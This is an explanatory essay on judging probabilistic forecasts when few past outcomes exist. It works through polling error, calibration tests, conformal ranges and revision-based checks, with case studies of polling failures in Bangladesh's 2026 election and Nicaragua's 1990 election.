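# Forecasting without a track record: elections in new democracies, emerging epidemics, new technologies and AI

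## What does a polling record do for a forecast?

A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of a future event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 90% chance that a senator keeps her seat. The forecasts people rely on most usually come with a track record, which consists of past forecasts of the same kind whose outcomes are now known. Forecasters use the record to correct the next forecast and to decide how sure of it they should be. Many questions have no such record. A country holding its first free election has no earlier polls to compare with earlier results. A new virus has no data from earlier seasons, and a new technology, including AI, may have only a few years of measurements.

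Polling in the United States has about as full a track record as any field of forecasting. Pollsters have worked there since the 1930s, and Silver Bulletin, the statistician Nate Silver's site, forecasts around 500 races in every midterm election. American elections are therefore a good place to see what a record does for a forecast before considering cases without one.

### From polls to a probability

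A poll measures the state of the race on the days of the interviews, and pollsters stress that it is not a forecast, as Evans notes in *Evolving approaches to election forecasting* (2015). Turning polls into a forecast takes several steps. Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne, a newer site with a model by the data journalist G. Elliott Morris, both publish detailed methods and follow much the same order.

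Forecasters start by averaging the polls in a race, with more weight on recent ones. They adjust each poll for the usual lean of the firm behind it, for whether the firm interviewed all adults or only likely voters, and for any national movement since the interviews. Then they blend the average with fundamentals (how the state normally votes, whether an incumbent is running, how much money each candidate has raised) and with the ratings of outside experts. This gives a single best estimate, such as a lead of 4 points.

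To turn estimated leads into a probability, the forecaster has to account for how far off such estimates tend to be. Both sites do this by simulation. A computer adds random errors to the estimated leads, records who wins, and repeats the exercise 40,000 times. The size of the errors is based on earlier elections. A candidate who wins 30,000 of the runs has a 75% chance. Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, notes that prediction-market traders also draw, directly or indirectly, on the polls and their past errors.

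### Sampling error and total error

A forecaster can compute one kind of polling error, sampling error, before anybody votes. It arises because a different sample would have given a slightly different answer. If a share p of n randomly chosen people back a candidate, the standard error of that share is about √(p(1 − p)/n), and the margin of error that newspapers print is plus or minus 1.96 times that. For 1,100 people and an even race, the standard error is 1.5 points and the margin of error is 3. Both figures double for the lead, because in a two-way race every point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

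This is sampling error, which comes only from chance in who is selected for the sample. Total error also includes all other sources of error, such as people missing from the pollster's list, people who do not answer, questions that respondents misread, and wrong guesses about who will turn out. No formula gives the size of total error, so measuring it requires waiting for the vote and comparing the poll with the result.

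Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state-level US elections between 1998 and 2014 with the results. The typical error (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight) was 3.5 points on a candidate's share of the vote, about twice what the reported margins of error imply. Ranges that should have contained the result 95% of the time did so for 73% of Senate polls, 74% of polls for governor and 88% of state presidential polls. The gap is not limited to the United States. Jennings and Wlezien, in *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space*, looked at averages of final-week polls in 16 countries where they knew the sample sizes. The average error was 1.8 points, compared with the 0.7 points that sampling theory predicted.

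Doubling a poll's margin of error is not a general rule for estimating its total error, as Andrew Gelman, one of Shirani-Mehr's co-authors, conceded in the discussion under *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. A biased sample does not become less biased as it grows, so a huge poll of volunteers can have a tiny margin of error and a large total error. A single election result also can't show whether a poll missed because of bias or chance. In the post's example, a 2012 poll of 609 people in Tennessee had the Republican at 63.4%, against 60.4% in the vote. Sampling alone gives that poll a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the miss could have been chance.

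### What past elections supply

At its simplest, a polling record gives a forecaster a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports that polls since 1998 have had the eventual winner ahead 78% of the time. A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable to the present one. For the presidential general-election polls of 2024 alone, the rate was 63%.

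Past elections also show how far polls miss on average. If a poll has the Democrat 2 points ahead and she wins by 6, the error by the usual measure is 4 points (Stevenson 2026, *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*). By that measure, American polls since 1998 have missed by 5.1 points on average, according to an analysis that Good Morning America published in 2024. AAPOR, the professional association of American pollsters, found average errors of 5.2 points in 2016, 5.3 in 2020 and 3.3 in 2024 in its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025).

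A polling record is a better guide to the size of errors than to their direction. Jennings and Wlezien found an average miss of 2.1 points on a party's share in the 1940s and 1950s and 2.0 points since 2000. By AAPOR's count, polls understated the Republicans in three presidential elections in a row, but over the decades polls have underestimated each party about equally often. Many firms responded to the recent run by weighting their samples to match how people had voted last time. Then in November 2026 the polls had the Democrats about 9 points ahead in the national House vote, and the party was on course to win by 13 or 14. Rothschild (2026), in *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, suggests that the industry's corrections for its old misses may have helped produce the new one. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, mostly blames pollsters'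 models of who would vote, especially those that relied most on past turnout. Either way, a forecaster who subtracts the last election's polling error assumes that it will recur.

A forecaster needs to know how widely polling errors spread, as well as their average. Four elections with misses of 3, 3, 3 and 3 points have the same average miss as four with misses of 0, 0, 0 and 12, but a 4-point lead is safe in every election of the first set and could be lost in one of the second. Errors also tend to be shared, both across races and among polls of the same race. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls of the same election shared an average bias of about 2 points, which averaging more polls does not remove. To measure shared errors, FiftyPlusOne reran its model on every cycle since 2006, recorded some 100,000 errors and split them into national, regional and local parts. Its designers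 still allow for rarer and larger misses than those data contain, because the 100,000 errors come from about ten elections and so include only about ten national errors.

Election results also let forecasters rank their sources by accuracy. In Stevenson's comparison of final polls for six close Senate races in 2026, the New York Times/Siena poll missed by 2.10 points on average and Emerson by 7.15, though Emerson had polled only four of the six. FiftyPlusOne similarly ranks types of evidence by past accuracy, and by Election Day its House forecast is roughly half polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings.

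Part of the difference between pollsters is a house effect, the consistent lean of one firm's results compared with other pollsters or with the outcome. If a firm keeps finding a 5-point Republican lead where other polls average a 2-point lead, its house effect is 3 points toward the Republicans. FiftyPlusOne finds effects of 1 to 4 points for some firms and 6 or 7 for a few. Since a lean seen in two or three polls may be noise, the site counts only a fraction n/(n + 5) of it for a firm with n polls, which is half after five polls and about nine tenths after fifty.

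Comparing polling firms with one another doesn't require an election, but it shows only which firms differ from the rest. In 2026, Rothschild reports, AtlasIntel had the Democrats 14.1 points ahead nationally when the polling average was 8.9, and the party was on course to win by roughly 13. Before the vote, nobody could have known from the polls alone that AtlasIntel was closer than the average.

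Finally, a record lets other people check the forecaster. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70 of every 100 events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. When FiftyPlusOne tested its model on past elections, candidates given a 75% chance won about 82% of the time, so the model's probabilities for them were somewhat too low. The test was out-of-sample, meaning that it covered cases the modellers had not used to build the model. To forecast the 2018 midterms as of July, for instance, they gave the model only the polls, ratings and results available by July 2018.

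The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by the forecasting company Good Judgment, compares the company's superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, with prices on the betting site Polymarket. Over 16 races the superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Brier scores can be compared fairly only on the same questions. FiftyPlusOne's much lower score of 0.029 for past House races is not comparable with these, because most House seats are never in doubt.

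A single outcome does little to show which forecast was best. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, lists forecasters and markets that gave the Democrats chances of 84% to 98% of taking the House, and the party's win is compatible with all of those forecasts.

### A lead of four points

A hypothetical example shows how much a forecast depends on the spread of polling errors. Suppose the polls put a candidate 4 points ahead on the eve of an election, and errors in the lead follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation that measures their typical size. She loses only if the polls overstate her lead by more than 4 points.

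If past errors had a standard deviation of 3 points, her 4-point lead equals 1.33 standard deviations. About 91% of a bell curve lies below that point, so she has about a 91% chance of winning. If the standard deviation was 8 points, the same lead equals half a standard deviation and her chance is 69%. If the polls had usually overstated her side's lead by 3 points, the forecaster would cut her lead to 1 point before calculating her chance.

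| What past elections showed | Standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No lean | 91% | 69% |
| Polls usually 3 points too kind to her side | 63% | 55% |

Both spreads are plausible. Sampling theory gives three points for the lead in a single poll of 1,100 people. Eight is close to the error in governors' races, where Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found a typical error of 3.9 points on one candidate's share, which makes 7.8 on the lead. In a similar illustration from Silver Bulletin, a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time when the margin of error is 5 points and 72% when it is 10.

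Without the record, the forecaster still has the 4-point lead, the sample size and the formula, but these would be the same whether the true spread was 3 points or 8. Averaging 91% and 69% gives 80%, which assumes the two spreads are equally likely, and that is another guess about the missing record. If the true spread is 8 points and the forecaster trusts the sample size and assumes 3, the favourite will win only 69% of the many such races forecast at 91%. The forecaster's Brier score would average about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Knowing the right spread would lower it to 0.21.

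Forecasters in young democracies are close to this position. For Brazil's 2014 presidential race, a modeller had "five to six historical data points" and at most 75 polls, according to Americas Quarterly's *Why There's No Nate Silver in Brazil*. Silver had used some 13,000 polls for the 2012 American election.

### What forecasters use instead

Some forecasters who lack a record pool elections from other countries, or outbreaks of related diseases, and use the forecast errors in those cases as a guide to the likely errors in their own forecasts. Silver Bulletin also uses other cases, on a small scale, when it estimates an unpolled district from polls in similar ones.

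Other models, called structural models, forecast from causes such as incumbency, economic growth or the rate at which an infection passes from person to person, rather than from what people say they will do. FiftyPlusOne runs a polling average and also a structural model that uses past results but no polls.

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from specialists. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019) explain in *Aggregating predictions from experts* that it is useful because people can draw on similar experiences and loose information where a statistical model needs direct examples.

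Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Polymarket's traders priced a win for the Democrat in Iowa's 2026 Senate race at 43 cents on the dollar, which would be read as a 43% chance.

Trend extrapolation takes the short run of data that exists and projects its recent rate of change forward. If a quantity has doubled in each of the past three years, the forecast is that it will double again next year.

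## How can a forecaster be judged with few outcomes or none?

Checking whether a forecaster is well calibrated takes more outcomes than most people would guess. Suppose she says 80% every time, but the events happen 65% of the time. That is a large error, because people expect one miss in five and get more than one in three. An observer can calculate in advance how many events it would take to detect it.

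By the usual statistical standard, the observer accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a forecaster whose 80% is right, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose true rate is 65%. If the 80% is right, the share of n independent events that happen will scatter around 0.80 with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.40/√n. A two-sided 5% test rejects the forecaster when the share lands more than 1.96 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.784/√n. If the true rate is 65%, the share scatters around 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.477/√n. It falls below the cutoff 80% of the time if the cutoff sits 0.84 standard deviations above 0.65, a distance of 0.401/√n. Together these distances have to fill the gap between 0.65 and 0.80:

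(0.784 + 0.401)/√n = 0.15, so √n = 7.9 and n is about 63.

Elections held every four years would take about 250 years to supply 63 outcomes. Ten elections would hardly help, because the observer could reject the 80% forecast only if four or fewer of the ten events happened, which has a 9% chance if the true rate is 65%. The number of events needed depends heavily on the size of the error. It would be 17 if the true rate were 50% and about 530 if it were 75%.

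### Telling presidential forecasters apart

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) did this kind of calculation for forecasts of American presidential elections in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. They made assumptions that favour the forecasters: each forecaster's skill is fixed, elections are independent of one another, and conditions never change. Conditions do change, so the time needed to judge forecasters should be longer than the paper reports.

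One analysis compares a forecaster who names the winner of each election with a pundit who flips a coin. The forecaster is right 75% of the time, which matches the record of FiveThirtyEight, the site Nate Silver founded, which had called three of the last four presidential elections correctly. After one election, she has a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the pundit, a 12.5% chance of being behind and a 50% chance of being level. Her chance of being ahead passes 95% only after 24 elections.

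| Forecaster's share of correct calls | Elections until she is 95% likely to lead the coin-flipper | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

They next compared forecasters who state probabilities. They assumed that the favourite's true chance is 89% in every election, which was FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. One forecaster always says 89%, and her rivals always say something lower. To be 95% likely to have a better Brier score, she needs 28 years against a rival who says 50%, 204 years against one who says 75%, and 2,588 years against one who says 85%. The last wait is so long because she beats the 85% rival only if favourites have won more than 87% of the time, the point halfway between the two forecasts, and it takes almost 650 elections for that to be 95% likely.

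In their most realistic exercise, Grimmer and colleagues treat FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. They drew whole electoral maps from it, in 40,000 simulated histories of 1,000 elections each, to see how long the model would take to outscore its rivals. On Brier scores for individual states, it took 68 years to outscore The Cycle, 84 to outscore The Economist's model and 88 to outscore the prices on PredictIt, a prediction market. It took 56 years to outscore FiveThirtyEight's own 2016 forecast, which was for a different election with a different Democratic candidate. When they scored the forecasts on the candidates' national electoral vote totals, it took from 116 to more than 4,000 years.

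The longest waits arise partly because some of these forecasts barely differed. Two forecasters who nearly agree are the hardest to tell apart, but choosing wrongly between them also does the least harm. The 96-year figure for a forecaster who is right three times in four is probably more worrying, because that forecaster has a substantial advantage over a coin.

### More races, and margins instead of winners

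An obvious reply is that a presidential election has 51 results, one for each state and the District of Columbia. Grimmer and colleagues answer with a formula. Let N be the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single hit-or-miss result, and ρ the correlation between the forecaster's successes in any two states in the same year. The variance of her measured accuracy is then

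σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T.

Adding states shrinks the left-hand term, but only more elections can shrink the right-hand one, because it does not contain N. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.2, one election gives as much information as 4.6 independent results. With 3,000 counties and the same correlation, it would give as much as just under five, and the correlation between counties is probably higher. If every state forecast were 80%, collecting the equivalent of the 63 independent events from the start of this section would take 14 elections, or 56 years.

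FiveThirtyEight's state forecasts for 2020 are an example of this. *The Polls and the U.S. Presidential Election in 2020 …. and 2024* (2023) compares them with the results. They did well on winners, with three wrong calls in 56 contests when the stated probabilities implied about five. They did worse on vote shares. For each state, the study gives Donald Trump's actual share as a percentile, from 0 to 100, within the range of outcomes that FiveThirtyEight had thought possible. The average should have been near 50 and was 69.5. If the 51 results were independent, an average that high would be almost impossible for an accurate forecaster. A rough allowance for correlation, which doubles the standard deviation, raises the probability to about 1.6%. That is still evidence of a fault, but much weaker. FiveThirtyEight had underestimated Trump in 47 of the 51, by 1.9 points on average, which could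 fairly be counted as one national error rather than 47 local ones.

Races for other offices also add data. Branstetter, Chian and colleagues assembled monthly forecasts of presidential, Senate and governor races from 2004 to 2022 in *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024). But forecasts of races held on the same day share errors, and Grimmer and colleagues doubt that skill in forecasting congressional races carries over to presidential ones.

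Andrew Gelman's better objection, in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, is that forecasters predict margins as well as winners, and a comparison that scores only wins and losses ignores the margins. Nobody who had seen the evidence in 1984 or 1996 would have given the two main candidates even odds.

Recording the margin of each result, and not only the winner, can reduce the number of elections needed to judge a forecaster. In the previous section's example, a candidate with a 4-point lead had a 91% chance of winning if the spread of polling errors was 3 points and a 69% chance if it was 8. An observer who records only whether such favourites win needs about 16 independent races for a 78% chance of detecting that the spread is 8 and not 3. An observer who records how many points each forecast missed by has an 86% chance after four races. Margins help much less when the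 forecasters' spreads are close. Telling a spread of 3 points from a spread of 4 takes about 36 elections even with the margins, or 144 years if elections are held every four years.

Gelman thinks forecasts are plainly better than coin flips, but he agrees that nobody will ever have the data to rank reasonable forecasts by accuracy alone. Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who had called 85% of winners since 1980 could be told apart from a coin-flipper only in 2028, and that showing she was better than a pundit who could recognise an obvious landslide would take longer still. Morris, then at FiveThirtyEight, suggested a fairer comparison than the coin, a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time. That seems right, since a forecaster is useful only for what she adds to what everyone already knows.

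One outcome can be strong evidence against an extreme forecast. In 2016 FiveThirtyEight gave Trump about a 30% chance of winning, while another forecaster gave Hillary Clinton 98%. Trump's win was 15 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second (30% against 2%), so an observer who had trusted both equally should then have favored FiveThirtyEight by 15 to 1. If the other forecaster had given Clinton 90%, the odds would have been only 3 to 1.

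### Ranges built from past errors

A forecaster with a short record can also give a range wide enough to contain the outcome at a chosen rate, instead of judging probabilities. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to build such ranges with conformal prediction, which doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other shape. The forecaster applies any forecasting method, good or bad, to n past cases that were not used to build it, then sorts the errors by size from smallest to largest. For a 95% range, the forecaster finds the error at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up, and adds it to and subtracts it from the new forecast.

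The reasoning depends only on how the errors rank by size. If the new case is comparable to the n past ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 gaps below, between and above the sorted past errors. With 19 past cases, the new error therefore has 19 chances in 20 of being no larger than the largest past error, so the 95% range is the forecast plus or minus that error. With 18 past cases, the chance is only 18 in 19, just under 95%, and the only range that guarantees 95% is infinitely wide.

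| Range wanted | Past cases needed | Years of four-yearly elections |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 16 |
| 90% | 9 | 36 |
| 95% | 19 | 76 |
| 99% | 99 | 396 |

FiftyPlusOne's ten or so national errors would be enough for a 90% range, extending to the largest error, but not for a finite 95% range. A forecaster can get a narrower range, or a 95% one, by assuming the errors follow a bell curve, but that range would then depend on the assumption as well as the past errors.

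Even 19 cases give a weaker guarantee than they appear to. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 19 past cases that a forecaster might have had, and she has only one of them. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* that with few cases, a particular range often contains a smaller share of new outcomes than stated. They met the problem in engineering, where a model of an aircraft may have few test results for any one region of the surface. With 19 cases, a 95% range has a 38% chance of containing fewer than 95% of new outcomes and a 14% chance of containing fewer than 90%. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) tabulates how many cases are needed for a firmer guarantee. To be 95% sure that the true share is within five points of 95% takes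 29 cases, and to be that sure it is within one point takes 1,806.

All of this requires the new case to be comparable to the old ones. The technical term is exchangeable, which means that putting the cases, old and new, in a different order wouldn't change how probable they are. They need not be independent, but the new case can't differ systematically from the old ones, and in politics it often does. American polls moved about 9 points in the last 70 days of the 1976 campaign and about 3 points in the same stretch of 1988, according to *whats gonna happen between now and november 5* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, and campaigns since have mostly been steadier. A forecast made in late August would have a much wider range if it drew on campaigns from the 1970s. Branstetter and colleagues found that state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 and have leaned Democratic since 2014, so a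 forecaster who assumed the earlier lean would continue would have corrected in the wrong direction.

When conditions change, forecasts can become much less accurate, and the old record contains no sign of it. If errors follow a bell curve and their typical size doubles, a range that used to hold 95% of outcomes holds 67%. Forecasters can give recent cases more weight, but that reduces the effective number of cases, which was already small. They can also borrow from similar cases elsewhere by partial pooling, which weights each source by its reliability. Both methods require judging which cases are similar, and a short record provides little evidence for that.

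### Coherent probabilities

Some faults in a forecaster's probabilities are visible before any outcome is known. The probabilities must be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. If a set of outcomes covers every possibility and only one of them can happen, their probabilities must add up to 100%. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, and an event can't be less likely to happen by a later deadline than by an earlier one.

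Some forecasting mistakes can be found before any outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to an election by June and 25% to an election by December. If she is willing to trade at those prices, an opponent can sell her, for 30 cents, a contract that pays a dollar if there is an election by June, and buy the equivalent December contract from her for 25 cents. An election by June is also an election by December, so whenever the June contract pays, the December one does too. The opponent therefore gains at least 5 cents whatever happens.

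A forecaster can be coherent just by saying 50% to every yes-or-no question about unrelated events, so modellers also use their judgement to check forecasts. Gelman's *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) describes how the team behind The Economist's forecast asked whether the model behaved sensibly as news arrived. For instance, they asked how far a surprisingly good poll for the Democrat in Ohio should move the forecast there and in other states. This can expose a badly built model, but it tests the model only against the modellers' own expectations.

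### Revisions nobody can predict

Forecasters usually update their forecasts, and the pattern of updates is also evidence of how well they forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance but expects to give it 75% next week, she should raise her forecast now, because it leaves out something she already believes. The expected value of her next forecast should therefore equal her current one, which makes the sequence of forecasts a martingale. Good forecasts can still move a great deal, but the expected rises and falls should balance.

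The economist William Nordhaus turned the idea into a check on forecasts of a single number. Revisions should average zero and should not be correlated with one another, so a run of small upward revisions suggests that the forecaster is absorbing old news slowly. In *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) extended this to forecasts that give a probability for every possible value. They proved that such a sequence is calibrated exactly when the forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, form a martingale, and they built a statistical test on that result.

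The same property limits how often a forecast can reverse itself. Gelman notes that a swing from 90% to 10% is possible but should be very unlikely. If forecasts are calibrated, events at 90% fail to happen one time in ten, and events that have dropped from 90% to 10% fail nine times in ten. Let q be the chance that a 90% forecast later drops to 10%. The chance of a drop followed by a failure, 0.9 × q, can't exceed the total chance of failure, 0.1, so q is at most one in nine. One such reversal wouldn't discredit a forecaster, but the chance of three in three unrelated races would be at most 1 in 729.

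### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to add up many smaller revisions. It measures the uncertainty in a probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and movement as the sum of the squared revisions. If a forecaster updates properly, her movement equals the fall in her uncertainty on average, over any stretch of time and whatever kind of news arrives.

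The proof starts with a single revision from p to p′. Movement is (p′ − p)², and the fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′). Movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − p′). At the time of the forecast, p is known and the expected value of p′ is p, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Adding up the revisions extends the result to the whole path.

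A forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, raises it to 30% and then 60%, and then sees it happen. Her revisions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.29. Her uncertainty fell from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to zero. The sum of squares is more than three times what we would expect from that fall, which looks like overreaction.

It need not be. Suppose that at each stage the news either raises her forecast to the next of those figures or rules the event out. For her forecasts to be right, the rise from 10% to 30% must happen one time in three, the rise from 30% to 60% one time in two, and the rise from 60% to 100% six times in ten. There are then four possible paths.

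| Path | Chance of this path | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0 | 66.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0 | 16.7% | 0.13 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0 | 6.7% | 0.49 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1 | 10% | 0.29 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the movements average exactly 0.09. A perfect forecaster who starts at 10% produces the suspicious-looking path one time in ten. Much more often, her forecast falls to zero with little movement, which brings the average down.

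A single path of forecasts can be strong evidence against a forecaster only if it is very turbulent. Augenblick and Rabin show that for an event that starts at 10%, a proper updater's movement exceeds 1.64 at most 5% of the time, and 0.29 is far below that. Too little movement is even harder to detect from a single path. Suppose a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he makes none, a proper forecast rises from 50% to 100% in steps so small that total movement is almost zero, and this happens in half of all such campaigns.

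Over many paths, a perfect forecaster's quiet and turbulent ones should balance, so a persistent surplus of movement is evidence of a flaw. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, the test detected a forecaster who somewhat overreacts to news 10% of the time with 10 paths, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100, while wrongly flagging a perfect one about 5% of the time. They applied it to 3,408 volunteers who had given probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. The surplus was 32% when the researchers left out the final outcomes, so the test worked without them. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to show excess movement in the second.

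A likely cause of such a surplus is overreaction to minor news. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, in experiments and in betting and financial markets. A forecaster following a slow question through months of minor news gets mostly weak evidence.

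The movement test and a calibration check catch different faults. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of news. Her forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, because each one is right given that piece of news, but they jump about without ever settling, so she fails the movement test. The movement test rarely catches a forecaster who starts from the wrong number. In the simulations, one who began at 60% when the right figure was 50%, and handled all later news correctly, failed it no more than 6% of the time, even with 100 paths. Checking whether her revisions drifted downward on average caught her 52% of the time with 100 paths. A forecaster who says 80% on the first day and never changes it passes both tests, because she has no revisions to examine. Catching her requires outcomes, either of the event itself or of seed questions, whose answers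 are already known or soon will be.

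## Why do the first polls in a new democracy go wrong?

On 9 February 2026, three days before a general election in Bangladesh, two organisations presented large surveys, one showing a tie and the other a landslide. The election was the country's first competitive one in 17 years. An uprising in 2024 had driven out the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, and the interim government had banned her party, the Awami League. That left the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) facing an alliance led by the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami.

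The International Institute of Law and Diplomacy (IILD) interviewed 63,115 voters and found that 44.1% backed the BNP's alliance and 43.9% backed Jamaat's, according to Prothom Alo's *IILD survey finds BNP and Jamaat locked in tight election race* (2026). Eminence Associates for Social Development (EASD) interviewed 41,500. According to Prothom Alo's *BNP-led alliance likely to get 208 seats, Jamaat-led alliance 46* (2026), it put the BNP at 66.3% of the vote and Jamaat at 11.9%, and projected 208 seats for the BNP's alliance and 46 for Jamaat's.

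The BNP won about 50% of the vote and 209 of the 300 seats. Jamaat won 32% of the vote and its main ally, the National Citizen Party, won 3%. Their alliance took 77 seats. IILD underestimated the BNP's vote by 6 points and overestimated the Jamaat alliance's by about 9. EASD was almost exactly right about the BNP's seats, but it overestimated the party's vote by 16 points and underestimated Jamaat's by 20.

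Sampling error explains very little of this. For a random sample of 63,115 people and a share of 44.1%, the margin of error is 0.4 points. IILD missed the BNP's share by 5.9 points, which is fifteen times that margin and the typical error of a random sample of about 70 people. IILD interviewed people in clusters, in five or six localities per constituency, which raises the sampling error, but the margin published with the survey was still only 0.9 points. Undecided voters don't explain the miss either. If all of IILD's 6.5% undecided had chosen the BNP, the party's lead would have been 6.7 points, less than half its actual lead.

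### What a reader could have checked

EASD told its audience that its survey was the largest of the election so far, but IILD presented one the same day that was 50% larger. Their sizes didn't help a reader choose between them, since a biased sample stays biased however large it is. Howard Schuman, a survey researcher at the University of Michigan, says in the university's *When to trust the polls* (2002) that about 1,000 people are enough for a reasonably accurate estimate in a country of any size.

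Three other organisations also published surveys in the last two weeks.

| Survey | People | BNP side | Jamaat side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IILD | 63,115 | 44.1% | 43.9% | 0.2 |
| CSI | 64,890 | 46.6% | 32.6% | 14.0 |
| Innovision | 5,147 | 52.8% | 31.0% | 21.8 |
| SHEBA/GGF | 10,000 | 73% | 21% | 52 |
| EASD | 41,500 | 66.3% | 13.6% | 52.7 |
| Result (BNP; Jamaat and National Citizen Party) | | 50.0% | 34.8% | 15.2 |

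Leads of 0.2 and 52.7 can't both be right, so a reader could tell before the vote that at least one survey was off by 25 points or more. The median of the five leads, 21.8, was within 7 points of the result, while the average, 28, was 13 points away.

Both surveys also included too few women, who are 49% of registered voters but made up 42% of IILD's respondents and only 36% of EASD's. Correcting this would have made EASD's estimate slightly worse. EASD found that 71.1% of women backed the BNP, which implies that about 64% of men did, so giving women their correct share raises the party's figure from 66.3% to about 67%.

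A better reason for doubt was that EASD's seat forecast did not fit its vote estimates well. In Bangladesh the candidate with the most votes in a constituency wins it. EASD put support for Jamaat's alliance at 18.6% in Khulna, the alliance's strongest region in the survey, and still gave it 46 seats nationwide. That is possible only if the alliance's voters were concentrated in a few dozen constituencies.

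Innovision Consulting had the smallest sample but came close on both parties' shares. Its head, Mohammad Rubaiyath Sarwar, told The Wire, an Indian news site, that Innovision telephoned people it had already interviewed at home in earlier rounds and compared each person's new answers with the old ones. This gave it a short record of its own, which showed who had changed sides and where undecided voters were going (26.6% of them to the BNP and about 15% to Jamaat), even without an earlier election to compare with. Still, part of its success was probably luck. Sarwar had projected a turnout of 75%, but the real figure was 59.4%, and he said he would not have projected a BNP landslide on a turnout of 60%.

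### Nicaragua and the interviewer's pen

In February 1990, a Washington Post and ABC News poll on Nicaragua's presidential election had the president, Daniel Ortega, ahead of Violeta Chamorro by 48% to 32%. Ortega's party, the Sandinista Front, had taken power in a revolution in 1979, and Chamorro stood for UNO, a coalition of opposition parties. She won that month by 54.7% to 40.8%, in the final count given by The New York Review of Books, so the poll was wrong about the lead by 30 points. Envío's *After the Poll Wars* (1990) lists other late polls that had Ortega 18, 27 and 32 points ahead. The Sandinistas' private surveys had agreed with the outside ones, which reassured the party, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sandinistas Conclude They Lost Touch With Populace*.

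Some polls did pick the right winner. *Pens and Polls in Nicaragua* (Bischoping and Schuman, 1992) sorted 17 polls by the party to which each pollster reputedly had ties. According to their count, as quoted in *A Surprising Defeat?* (Pallmeyer, 2006), all seven polls with Sandinista ties had Ortega far ahead, while nine of the ten with UNO ties correctly had Chamorro ahead. Nine of the 17 polls were therefore right, but that majority depended on how many polls each camp happened to produce.

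A careful reader of the polls before Nicaragua's 1990 election would probably have trusted the wrong ones. Shortly before the vote, *Nicaragua's Poll Wars* (1990), an article in Envío, a magazine of the Central American University in Managua, compared the pollsters. Greenberg-Lake, a Washington firm, published its methods in full, drew its sample from new voter lists and covered the whole country. Its polls in El Salvador and Paraguay had come within 3% of the results. Borge and Associates worked for a newspaper that Chamorro owned, and the paper refused to release the full questionnaire. CID-Gallup had misjudged a Salvadoran election. The article favored Greenberg-Lake, whose last poll put Ortega 27 points ahead. The magazine was not neutral, since the university had commissioned polls from another firm, ECO, that also showed Ortega winning, but the article used the criteria that a textbook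 would recommend.

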